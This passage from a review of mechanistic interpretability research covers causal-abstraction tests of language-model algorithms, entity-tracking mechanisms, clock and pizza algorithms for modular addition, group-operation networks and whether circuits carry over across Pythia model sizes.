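The left-boundary algorithm scored highest, but it is also the weakest claim. If Alpaca checks both boundaries, it checks the lower one, so both algorithms can be true of it. The evidence favours separate boundary checks over a stored interval or midpoint, and the two-check algorithm describes more of the computation.

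### The same checks on new prompts

Wu and colleagues then kept the mapping fixed and changed the prompts. For the left-boundary algorithm, they learned a mapping on prompts that all used the range $5.49 to $8.49, and tested it on prompts that used the range $2.51 to $5.51. Its accuracy was 0.94 on the old range and 0.95 on the new one.

Adding irrelevant text before the instruction lowered the two-check algorithm's best accuracy only from 0.86 to 0.83. Asking for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no" had the same effect. With the changed answer words, the mapping got worse mainly in the top layers at the final token, which suggests that Alpaca combines the results of the checks with the required wording there.

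Both the algorithm and its location therefore carried over. The pattern of scores across places stayed much the same, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.99 with the original patterns. The best scores alone would not rule out that the checks had moved between tests, because each is the highest across all the places tested. But the changes were mild. Every prompt still asked whether a dollar amount lay between two others, so the tests don't show whether Alpaca compares dates or weights in this way.

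A control experiment by Wu and colleagues shows why the new prompts mattered. In a LLaMA model with random weights, their search found mappings with up to 69% accuracy, about the same as always predicting the most common answer. On the new prompts, the accuracy of all these mappings fell to 0%. Sutter and colleagues' later results with untrained networks make such a check more important.

The two-check algorithm also partly described Alpaca's mistakes. Its best accuracy was 0.88 on prompts that Alpaca answered correctly and 0.71 on prompts that it got wrong. Wu and colleagues think Alpaca may use the same mechanism in both cases and narrowly miss the right answer when it errs. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), Huang, Tao and colleagues found that changing the currency format lowered another model's accuracy on the price task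 from 96% to 91%. Checking whether the model still computed the known variables predicted well which of its answers were right, with a score of 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Looking up an item in a list

Results for entity tracking were more mixed. Suppose a model reads "The bottle is in box C, the pen is in box A, the ball is in box Q, and the rock is in box N" and must then say which box the rock is in. Studies of lists with two or three such groups had found that models retrieve the answer by position. Here, the model would find that the rock is in the fourth group, then retrieve the box from that group. With seven groups, researchers still found this mechanism, but it predicted the model's behaviour poorly.

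*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested lists of up to 20 groups and considered two more mechanisms. A lexical mechanism looks for the group that contains the word in the question, such as "rock". A reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself.

The reflexive mechanism gets around a limit on a transformer's attention, which can only look back at earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the model can't store anything about tea at "Tim", because "tea" comes later. So if the question is "Who loves tea?", it can't search the names for one marked with "tea". Instead, it can copy a pointer to "Tim" forward to "tea" as it processes the list. When the question mentions tea, the model retrieves the pointer and follows it back to "Tim".

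On an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms give the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues paired each prompt with another that reordered the items. For the list above, the second prompt might put the bottle in box Q, the ball in box A, the pen in box C and the rock in box N, and ask where the pen is. They copied the activity at this prompt's last token into the run on the first prompt, at the last layer before the model retrieves an answer. Each mechanism then predicts a different box:

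| What the copied activity refers to | What this picks out in the first list | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The third group (positional) | The ball's box | Q |
| The pen (lexical) | The pen's box | A |
| Box C (reflexive) | Box C itself | C |
| Nothing that the model uses | The rock's box, as before | N |

The answer "C" doesn't show whether the copied activity contains a pointer to the answer or the answer itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second prompt so that its answer appeared nowhere in the first. The model no longer gave that answer, as expected if the activity held a pointer with nothing to point at. When they copied the activity one layer later, after retrieval, the model did give that answer, so the earlier result wasn't just the model suppressing words absent from the first prompt.

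### Three mechanisms in longer lists

In Gemma 2 2B with 20 groups, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined the answer when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list. When it pointed to the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and the lexical and reflexive mechanisms accounted for many of the others. The reflexive mechanism was stronger when the answer came first in its group, and the lexical mechanism was stronger when the answer came last. In many of the remaining cases, the model chose a group close to the one the positional mechanism pointed to.

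The researchers tested two models on lists of 3 to 20 groups, and position became less reliable in the middle of the list as the list grew. They found the same general pattern in nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested all nine on two tasks, and two of them on all ten tasks, which ranged from musicians and instruments to entries in a Python dictionary.

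They then combined the mechanisms in one high-level model. Let p, l and r be the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The score for the answer in group i is

Y(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_lex(l) · 1[i = l] + w_ref(r) · 1[i = r].

The first term is a bell curve centred on group p. Its width, σ, depends on where p is in the list, so this term can be precise at the ends of the list and vague in the middle. The other two terms each add to the score of a single group. The model converts the scores into a probability for each group's answer.

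The researchers fitted this formula to results from swaps and compared its predictions with the language model's probabilities on other combinations of p, l and r. The table shows how similar the two were for Gemma 2 2B on a task about musicians, where 1 means identical.

| High-level model | Answer first in its group | Answer second | Answer third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
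| Without the lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without the positional mechanism | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Position only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position only, as one exact group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The old claim, that the model retrieves from one exact position, did worse than treating every group as equally likely. Much of the improvement came from replacing the exact position with a bell curve, which alone raised average similarity from 0.44 to 0.76. Adding the other mechanisms raised it to 0.95. Position still matters in long lists, but in the middle it often identifies only an approximate location.

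The researchers averaged the language model's probabilities over 150 swaps for each combination of p, l and r, which removes much of the variation between prompts. A similarity of 0.95 therefore does not mean that the formula predicts 95% of individual answers. They fitted the formula to only two of the nine models. For a list of 20 groups, it has 44 adjustable numbers, including separate lexical and reflexive weights for every group, so it would need new weights for a 21st group.

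Other changes to the text had less effect than list length until the prompt became very long. Rephrasing each group did not change how the mechanisms behaved. In Gemma 2 2B, they also stayed much the same when filler sentences made the prompt up to ten times longer. With more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional information became less precise. At 10,000 tokens of filler, the model had almost no positional information about the first half of the list, apart from the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this may help explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

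### What remains of the claim about position

The claim that "the model retrieves by position" describes an algorithm without naming any heads or neurons. It still failed within a single network when the list got longer, because it described the computation at the wrong level of detail.

An even coarser claim has lasted longer: the model gives related items a common tag, which it later uses to find one from the other. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) recounts how researchers first proposed this and then identified the tag as the group's place in the list. The three-mechanism account keeps the idea of a common tag but revises what the tag is, adding lexical and reflexive tags to the positional one. The coarser claim is therefore true of both short and long lists, but it doesn't predict which box the model will name after a swap, or which nearby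 groups it is likely to confuse.

The more detailed account predicts both, and its general pattern appeared in all nine models. So a claim can describe the algorithm in more detail without being tied to the parts of one network. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) measures the balance between the mechanisms by dividing the share of answers that follow position by the combined share that follow the lexical and reflexive mechanisms. With shares of 40%, 30% and 20%, for example, the ratio would be 0.8. The study uses this ratio to examine how the balance depends on a network's positional encoding, its way of representing word order.

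Two other recent studies examine when models put related items together. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), the researchers gave Qwen and Pythia models two objects, each with one colour in reality and another in a painting. At each object's token, the researchers could read that object's colours from the activity only slightly better than the other object's, and this advantage disappeared after about 16 filler sentences. They conclude that the models go back to the original words when a question requires it, rather than keeping the colours in a dedicated slot.

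*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) proposes that when items in a list change places, a model may keep a compact record of the exchange and apply it only when answering, without updating its representation of the whole list. If so, "the model keeps track of where things are" would be true of its answers but misleading about what it stores. Someone who read the stored pairs before the question could find the old locations.

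### Assigning different algorithms to different inputs

The three-mechanism formula draws on an earlier method for combining high-level models. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, then tested what the network had computed by each layer. Up to layer 4, it held the three numbers separately. At layer 11, they could find only the total. Between those layers, no informative hypothesis was fully accurate, though the hypothesis that the network had added the first two numbers was more accurate than those for the other partial sums.

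An intermediate score, such as 70% of swaps succeeding, could mean that the hypothesis is right about most inputs or that it is a misleading description of all of them. Pîslar and colleagues therefore allowed different inputs to have different high-level models. For some inputs, the layer might already hold the sum of the first two numbers, while for others it might still hold the numbers separately. Inputs that fit neither description are assigned to a trivial model, which is always accurate but explains nothing because it specifies no intermediate steps.

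This creates a trade-off between accuracy and what they call strength:

strength = 1 − (number of inputs assigned to the trivial model) / (number of all inputs).

The procedure starts with a required accuracy. It finds the high-level model that covers the most inputs at that accuracy, assigns those inputs to that model, and repeats the search on the rest. The strength is the fraction of inputs covered, so if the high-level models together cover 750 of the 1,000 possible sums, the strength is 0.75.

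They also applied the method to a logic task with 64 possible inputs. When they required perfect accuracy, no single high-level model covered more than half of the inputs, but one combination of models covered 75% and another covered 88%. When they required an accuracy of only 0.8, every high-level model covered all the inputs by itself. A researcher could therefore make an approximate claim about every input or an exact claim about most of them.

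Some of this gain is automatic. The procedure starts with the best single model and adds others, so it will normally cover at least as many inputs as that model does. More importantly, it assigns each input to a model using the results of swaps on the full set of inputs. It has no rule for assigning untested inputs, so these coverage figures don't show how well the combined explanation would carry over to new ones.

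The results also don't establish that the network uses several algorithms. It may perform the same steps on two inputs but complete them at different layers, so that layer 7 holds a partial sum for one input and separate numbers for the other. The claim about the algorithm would then be true for both inputs, and only the claim about which layer completes which step would be false.

### Finding where an explanation holds

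In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) give a way to predict whether an explanation will hold on a new input. They start with a mapping that works only some of the time, and draw a graph in which each point is an input that the model answers correctly. They join two inputs if swaps between them have the predicted effect in both directions. The explanation holds on a group of inputs if at least 98% of the pairs in it are joined. They then train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to the group. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) had already used such graphs but required every pair to be joined, so a single failed swap could exclude an input.

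They used this method to retest retrieval by position in Gemma 2 2B, with lists of ten groups. The model answered over 98% of the questions correctly, but the positional explanation joined only 24% of pairs. The well-explained inputs were mostly questions about the first three groups or the last one. They used this pattern as a rule to select new prompts, and the explanation was 90% accurate on those. If the selected prompts were spread evenly over the four positions, a place in the model with no effect would score about 25%, because three quarters of the swaps should change the answer.

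The claim that the model retrieves by position when the question is about the first three groups or the last is more guiding, in Blanchard and colleagues' sense, than the original claim, because it states where it applies. It is also easy to use, since a person can tell from the prompt whether it applies. A second classifier, which used sparse autoencoder features, raised the accuracy to 98%, but using it requires running the model and reading its internal activity.

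An explanation that leaves out a variable can also appear to work if the inputs don't expose the omission. Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on a logic task where the answer is true if A and B are both true, or if C is true. Swaps at one place in layer 7 succeeded 78% of the time under the hypothesis that this place held the final answer. The hypothesis worked among inputs where A and B were not both true, and on those inputs the answer is the value of C.

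The place in fact held C, and we can check that this explains the score. If each condition is true half the time and they are independent, "A and B" is true a quarter of the time. Swapping C then gives the wrong prediction only when C is false in the source input and the two inputs differ on "A and B". This happens with probability 0.5 × (2 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.19, so a place that held only C would score about 0.81. This is close to the score Li and colleagues found, and shows how a partial mechanism can be mistaken for a complete one. By repeating the diagnosis, they recovered all the intermediate steps and ruled out another algorithm that always gives the same answers.

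A third experiment tested a mapping that was supposed to isolate the language spoken in a city from other facts, such as its country or time zone, in Llama 3.1 8B. The mapping was only 14.3% accurate on new examples, but the method found groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities within which it was about 98% accurate. Swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should leave the answer unchanged, though, so a part of the model that has no effect on the answer would also pass this test. Li and colleagues rightly treat the result as a failure to represent language in general.

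### Simplified networks on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers often simplify a network's activity before describing its algorithm, and the simplification may be accurate only on familiar inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, 2023) tested this with small transformers that had learned to match brackets. For example, after "( [ ]" the next closing bracket must be ")". The training data had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep.

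An attention head weights earlier tokens by comparing a vector from the current token, called a query, with vectors from the earlier tokens, called keys. Friedman and colleagues simplified a network by keeping only the most prominent directions in these vectors. With four directions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network often made different predictions. Anyone who studied only the simplified network would have underestimated how well the original generalised.

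Another simplification made the opposite error. It replaced each head's spread of attention with attention to the single highest-scoring token. The simplified network matched the original closely on new patterns but did slightly better on deeper nesting. There, the original sometimes gave the right token the most attention but still made a mistake because it also attended to other tokens. The simple rule "look at the latest unmatched bracket" therefore described most of the network's behaviour well but left out the cause of some of its mistakes.

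The researchers found a similar gap in four-layer transformers trained to complete Java code. Simplified heads matched the original less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on new Java code. The gap was largest when the network had to repeat an earlier name. In the worst case, simplifying one head reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% for Java and 61% for the other languages. But the researchers found no clear gap for Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because real code provides other clues about which bracket comes next.

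One likely cause is that the most prominent directions aren't always the ones that matter on harder inputs. In the bracket task, the simplified vectors seemed to capture whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but not all the finer distinctions between depths. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a simpler case, in which a network had learned one easy feature and one hard feature of its inputs. Keeping two directions preserved the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four.

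One response is to choose a mapping for its performance under the worst of several conditions. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, start with the observed distribution of background conditions, ρ̂, and consider every distribution ρ within a distance ε of it. In the notation used earlier, the error of a mapping τ is

error(τ) = max over ρ within ε of ρ̂ of E over i drawn from q of D(τ(Run(L with i)), Run(H with ω(i))),

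where both models run under the conditions ρ, q is a distribution over interventions, and D measures the difference between the two resulting distributions. Their method looks for the mapping with the smallest such error. Setting ε to zero considers only the observed conditions, while a larger ε protects against larger changes. In simple linear simulations, this protection made the mapping slightly less accurate under the original conditions and more accurate as the data changed. They tested the method on small causal models, battery-manufacturing data and coloured images of digits, but not on language models. The guarantee also covers only changes within the chosen distance, and it is unclear how anyone would choose a distance that includes a longer list or a deeper nesting of brackets.

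## Do networks trained separately on the same task find the same algorithm?

Separately trained networks are easier to compare when they are small, because researchers can sometimes work out a small network's whole computation. Their favourite task is modular addition, in which the network receives two whole numbers from 0 to n − 1 and has to give the remainder after dividing their sum by n. For example, 10 + 5 is 3 when n is 12, as on a clock face.

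### Adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that small transformers had learned to do this by rotation about a circle. This method is now called the clock algorithm. It places each number a at an angle wa, where w is 360° × k/n and k is a whole number called the frequency. The network stores the number as the pair (cos wa, sin wa), and combines two numbers with the school formulas for the sum of two angles:

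cos(w(a+b)) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin(w(a+b)) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

It then gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which is highest when c is correct.

For 10 + 5 with n = 12 and k = 1, each step is 30°. The number 10 is at 300°, or (0.5, −0.87), and 5 is at 150°, or (−0.87, 0.5). The first formula gives −0.43 + 0.43 = 0 and the second gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The point (0, 1) is at 90°, which is three steps from 0°, so the answer is 3. The number 3 scores 1, while 2 and 4 each score 0.87.

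With a larger n, the wrong answers next to the right one score almost as well. If n is 59 and k is 1, they each score 0.99. Networks therefore use several circles with different frequencies and add up the scores. With frequencies of 3, 17 and 44, for example, the right answer scores 3 and its neighbours each score about 0.7.

### Averaging points instead

The clock algorithm has to multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention can do this, because it multiplies the information it moves by weights that depend on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers with n = 59 and fixed the attention weights in some of them, which removed this ability. These networks still learned to get every sum right, but by another method, which the researchers called the pizza algorithm.

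It starts with the same circle but takes the midpoint between the two numbers. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the direction of the midpoint is enough to find the answer. Doubling its angle gives the angle of the sum:

| Sum (n = 12) | Angle of midpoint | Doubled | Answer | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 2 | 45° | 90° | 3 | 0.97 |
| 9 + 6 | 225° | 450°, or 90° | 3 | 0.71 |
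| 10 + 5 | 225° | 450°, or 90° | 3 | 0.26 |
| 9 + 3 | none | none | unclear | 0 |

Doubling an angle might seem to need multiplication too, but |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and neurons can easily compute absolute values, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The weakness of the method is in the last row. If two numbers are opposite each other, their midpoint is at the centre and has no direction. In general, the score is the clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre:

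pizza score = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

The network's confidence in the right answer therefore depends on the difference between the two numbers, a and b. Zhong and colleagues used this to tell the pizza algorithm from the clock algorithm. When they kept only one circle in a network with fixed attention, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at certain differences. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the outputs from each isolated circle, while the clock formula explained about 75%. When they did the same to a network with ordinary attention, its accuracy didn't depend on the difference.

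They then trained networks between these extremes, mixing learned and fixed attention in different proportions. Networks with mostly fixed attention used the pizza method and those with mostly learned attention used the clock method, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed a larger share of learned attention to use the clock method. Some networks may use one method on some circles and the other on the rest.

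So a claim about an algorithm can fail to carry over to another network that has the same training data and gives the same answers, even if the claim doesn't mention particular neurons. A coarser claim, that networks place the numbers on circles, covers both the clock and pizza algorithms. But among transformers that solved the task, only 34% of those with one layer clearly did this, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and the researchers left analyzing those networks for later work.

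### One scheme for clocks and pizzas

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, which resembles a method based on the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose we want to add 8 and 11 modulo 15, which is 3 × 5. The sum leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 3, and 4 after division by 5. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of equally spaced numbers, called a coset, and 4 is the only number from 0 to 14 in both sets.

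A neuron can represent such a set if its activity rises and falls like a wave as the number increases. If n is 15, a wave with five cycles has the same value for any two numbers that differ by 3. If n is 59, which is prime, no wave can do this exactly, but one with 20 cycles comes close. McCracken and colleagues call a run of numbers for which the wave has nearly the same value, such as 1, 4, 7 and 10, an approximate coset. On their account, each frequency gives higher scores to an approximate coset that contains the right answer, and that answer has the highest total when the scores from all the frequencies are added.

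In both transformers and MLP networks trained with one to four layers, nearly every first-layer neuron's input was close to a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*. Replacing neurons with fitted waves usually preserved accuracy, although later transformer layers also needed waves in *a* + *b*.

The scheme predicts how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose it picks m frequencies at random. The right answer then scores m, and with probability at least ρ it beats every wrong answer by more than δm, provided that

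m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

Five frequencies for n = 59, or nine for n = 5,900, are enough to give a 90% chance that the right answer's score beats every other answer's by at least a tenth of its own value. The number of frequencies in trained clocks, pizzas and MLPs did grow roughly with the logarithm of n.

Neither of the finer descriptions came with such a prediction, but someone who knew only about the clock could have derived it, because the derivation assumes only that scores are sums of cosines, which is the clock's scoring rule. A more distinctive prediction is that when n has suitable factors, networks should prefer frequencies that give exact cosets. They did so for n = 66 in every architecture.

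The scheme also has gaps. MLPs with one hidden layer and no learned embedding of the numbers use about n/2 frequencies, far more than they need. Networks with an added layer or embedding use fewer frequencies, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why. They also can't predict how many neurons each frequency needs. Because the scheme leaves out how a network combines the two numbers, it doesn't predict which sums a network reduced to one circle will get wrong, whereas the pizza formula does.

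A later paper by much of the same group, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), disputes the original distinction between clock and pizza networks. The researchers studied all the neurons with a given frequency together, in hundreds of networks. Networks with fixed and learned attention both produced nearly the same pizza pattern in the first layer of neurons. The researchers found this pattern even in a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

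If so, the pizza description is more general than it first seemed, and the abstract scheme had less to unify. But Zhong and colleagues had measured a difference in the outputs. On a scale where 0 means that confidence in the right answer depends only on the difference between the two numbers, their pizza network scored 0.17 and their clock network 0.85. Both findings could be right if similar activity in the first layer leads to different outputs later. The networks would then share an algorithm at one stage but be less similar over the whole computation.

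### Shuffling five cards

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of reversible operations in which doing any two in a row has the same effect as doing some single operation in the set. The 120 ways of reordering five cards form another group. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to take two of these reorderings and name the single reordering that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

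They proposed an algorithm that generalises the clock. A representation, in the mathematical sense, assigns a matrix to each operation so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining operations. The network looks up the matrices for the two inputs, multiplies them, and compares the result with the matrix for each possible answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, which gives the clock. The simplest useful representation of the shuffles assigns each one a single number, 1 if it takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. Two odd shuffles give (−1) × (−1) = 1, so their combination is even, which rules out 60 of the 120 possible answers. Other representations use larger matrices and can identify the answer uniquely.

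Chughtai and colleagues reported signs of this algorithm in two architectures and seven groups, but the representations varied. They trained 50 networks on the five-card task that differed only in their random start. Most learned the odd-or-even representation and the standard representation, which uses 4 × 4 matrices. Some learned others, and the number of representations each network learned also varied. Some networks learned 5 × 5 matrices, and the standard representation was much more common than another that also used 4 × 4 matrices. These results contradicted the researchers' expectation that networks would prefer representations with small matrices.

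"A Toy Model of Universality" presents its results as evidence for weak universality, meaning that networks share general principles, and against strong universality, meaning that they share particular features and circuits. On this account, if you know the algorithm and the group, you have a short list of representations to look for in the next network, but you have to examine the network to find out which ones it uses.

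However, the shared algorithm may have been misidentified. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same set-up and found no evidence that networks multiply matrices, except in the odd-or-even case. They argue that neurons test whether the answer belongs to particular cosets, such as the 24 shuffles that move card 1 to position 5.

One neuron might test whether two successive shuffles move card 1 to position 5. It would assign the five positions the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The first shuffle moves card 1 to some position, which the neuron would represent by its number. The second shuffle moves the card in some position to position 5, and the neuron would represent that position by the negative of its number. The two values add to zero only if the positions are the same, in which case card 1 ends up in position 5. Twenty-five such tests,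 one for each card and final position, are enough to identify any shuffle.

An ordinary neuron outputs zero when its total is negative or zero, so the network needs extra neurons to tell the two cases apart. Stander and colleagues replaced this rule with the absolute value, which is zero only when the total is zero. The networks' average error, already tiny, fell by a factor of several million. They say that the matrix account doesn't predict this improvement. They also show that counting the cosets shared by two shuffles gives scores that correlate with the matrix method's scores. The match between the matrix method's scores and the networks' outputs was therefore weak evidence that the networks multiply matrices.

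*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that each side had described part of the same structure. The matrices rearrange a small set of learned vectors, which makes neurons respond to cosets. This structure also explains which representations are common. The standard representation needs only 5 vectors, and so at least 5² = 25 neurons, while the less common one with matrices of the same size needs 10 vectors and at least 100 neurons.

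Wu and colleagues tested the account by turning it into a computer program that proves a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. Across 100 networks trained on the five-card task, the program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 but gave no useful guarantee for about half. A similar program based on cosets alone gave a guarantee of 0% for every network. That program may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions, so its result doesn't refute the coset account. But when Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account couldn't describe, the results went in the same direction, so passing those interventions is only weak support for the coset account.

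All 100 networks had the single-neuron properties that the two earlier papers reported, but the fuller account of how the neurons work together held for only about half. Here, the detailed description of single neurons carried over better than the description of the algorithm.

### Was the common level predicted in advance?

If researchers may keep loosening a description until it fits every network they have examined, they will always find a common level. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge doing some of this. They first expected networks to follow the exact Chinese remainder theorem when n has suitable factors, and early results seemed to support this. But many networks learned only one frequency that fitted the theorem, along with others that didn't. The researchers could see no important difference between neurons with the fitting frequency and neurons with the others, so they widened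 the category from cosets to approximate cosets.

The definition of the wider category sets no useful limit on the length of the run, so an approximate coset may even include every number. If a neuron's activity follows a wave, we would expect it to be active on a run of neighbouring numbers anyway. The evidence for a shared mechanism therefore comes mainly from the waves themselves and the number of frequencies.

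Kim argues that evidence about one realisation supports conclusions about another only if the two are alike in the relevant way. Clocks and pizzas both use waves, so the wave account gives us some reason to expect waves in the next network. Calling both approximate remainder methods adds little to that expectation unless it leads to a further prediction that could fail. McCracken and colleagues offer one such prediction, that networks trained on all other groups will also use cosets or approximate cosets. They had not tested the groups between the simplest, such as addition modulo a prime, and the full set of shuffles.

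Chughtai and colleagues derived the matrix algorithm from mathematics and then checked its predictions, which largely matched the networks' outputs. But other researchers couldn't find its central step. Predicting a pattern in advance guards against fitting the description to the data, but a different algorithm could still produce the same pattern.

### Addition in language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a version of the clock in three language models, even though such models learn arithmetic from text along with everything else. They gave all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 to GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have 6 to 8 billion parameters. The models represented each number by its position on a kind of helix that combines a line with four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100.

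To check that GPT-J used this structure, they replaced its activity for the first number with a helix described by nine quantities. This raised the right answer's score by up to 7.2 points, compared with 8.3 for the real activity and 3.1 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. They propose that attention heads then move the two helices to the last token, MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later blocks turn it into an answer.

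They could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, which is what would make this a clock. They suspect the model uses the formulas for adding angles but admit that it may also use other methods. The helix for the sum mattered less in Llama than in the other two models. For division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, the helix for the input number did worse than a general-purpose summary of the activity with the same number of dimensions.

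Nikankin and colleagues studied the same three models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They argue that the models have no single algorithm for arithmetic and rely on a "bag of heuristics", many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) lists the kinds of pattern, including results within some range, results with a certain remainder and sums of two identical numbers. For 37 + 25, one neuron might boost answers between 55 and 65 and another might boost answers ending in 2, which would make 62 the only answer boosted by both.

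These accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that favours answers ending in 2 follows a pattern that repeats every 10, which is one of the periods in the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs to about 4,600 important neurons in GPT-J as combinations of waves with the helix's periods, and the modelled inputs gave roughly 75% of the performance of the real ones. Whether we say that the neurons read a helix or apply heuristics therefore depends partly on how finely we describe them. But "clock" also implies a specific way of combining the two numbers, and the evidence for that is weaker.

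*Close enough?* (2026) reports that Baeumel and colleagues found separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits, even in models that read a three-digit number as one token.

The toy networks therefore helped researchers find periodic representations in language models, and the idea of combining several partial answers seems to carry over too, but the particular circles do not. A network trained only on addition modulo 12 might well use a circle with 12 points. But *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), by Feucht and colleagues, found that Llama 3.1 8B uses base-10 addition to reason about months and other repeating sequences. As *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) explains, the model reuses one addition mechanism for months, weekdays and hours, so someone looking for a separate 12-point calculator for months would be looking for the wrong thing. Training on many tasks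 favors reusing a mechanism across them, which isn't possible for a network trained on a single task.

*Convergent Evolution* (2026) found periodic structure in how all the language models it studied represent numbers. But only some combinations of data, architecture, tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and training method produced representations that let a simple linear readout separate numbers by their remainder after division. Finding periodic structure in a new model therefore doesn't establish that the model can use it to add.

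## Do findings from small language models hold in larger ones?

Researchers study small language models because they take less compute to run and patch, but people mostly use much larger ones. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* that most circuit research concerns models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer. Separately trained toy networks can solve the same task by different algorithms, so a small and a large model may use different algorithms even when they give the same answers.

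### The same steps with different heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They studied the Pythia models, which EleutherAI trained on the same text, saving 154 copies of each during training, from the untrained network to one that had read 300 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues traced circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They measured only behaviour in the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models, because searching those for circuits took too much compute.

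The study used four tasks: indirect object identification, completing a sentence with a year later than the one it mentions, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, and choosing "he" or "she" to match a name. At each stage of training, it searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

Models of different sizes learned each task after training on roughly the same amount of text, and the attention heads involved appeared at about the same time. For example, name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the end of the sentence, appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens. But individual heads sometimes changed function. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 in layer 4 started copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Other heads took over the copying, and the model's performance hardly changed.

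To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, the researchers divided indirect object identification into three steps:

- Induction heads and duplicate-token heads detect that a name has occurred twice.
- S-inhibition heads use this to steer the name-mover heads away from the repeated name.
- Name-mover heads raise the score of the remaining name, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated one.

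They measured each step with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one part passes to another:

share = (effect of ablating the expected kind of head) / (effect of ablating all heads that could affect the same target).

If ablating every head that feeds the name-mover heads reduces the correct name's lead by 2 points, and ablating only the S-inhibition heads reduces it by 1.4 points, the S-inhibition heads' share of the total reduction is 70%.

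The researchers reclassified heads by function at every stage, so a share could stay high even if different heads performed the function. The table separates this measure from measures of particular parts.

| Measure | What it concerns | During training | As models get larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares for the three steps | Algorithm | Stayed fairly level once the circuit had formed | Mostly above 50% from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters |
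| Which heads do a given job | Parts | Changed, sometimes abruptly | No direct comparison, since head numbers don't correspond |
| Overlap between a model's circuits at different stages | Parts | Varied, in one task even late in training | Larger models' circuits changed less |
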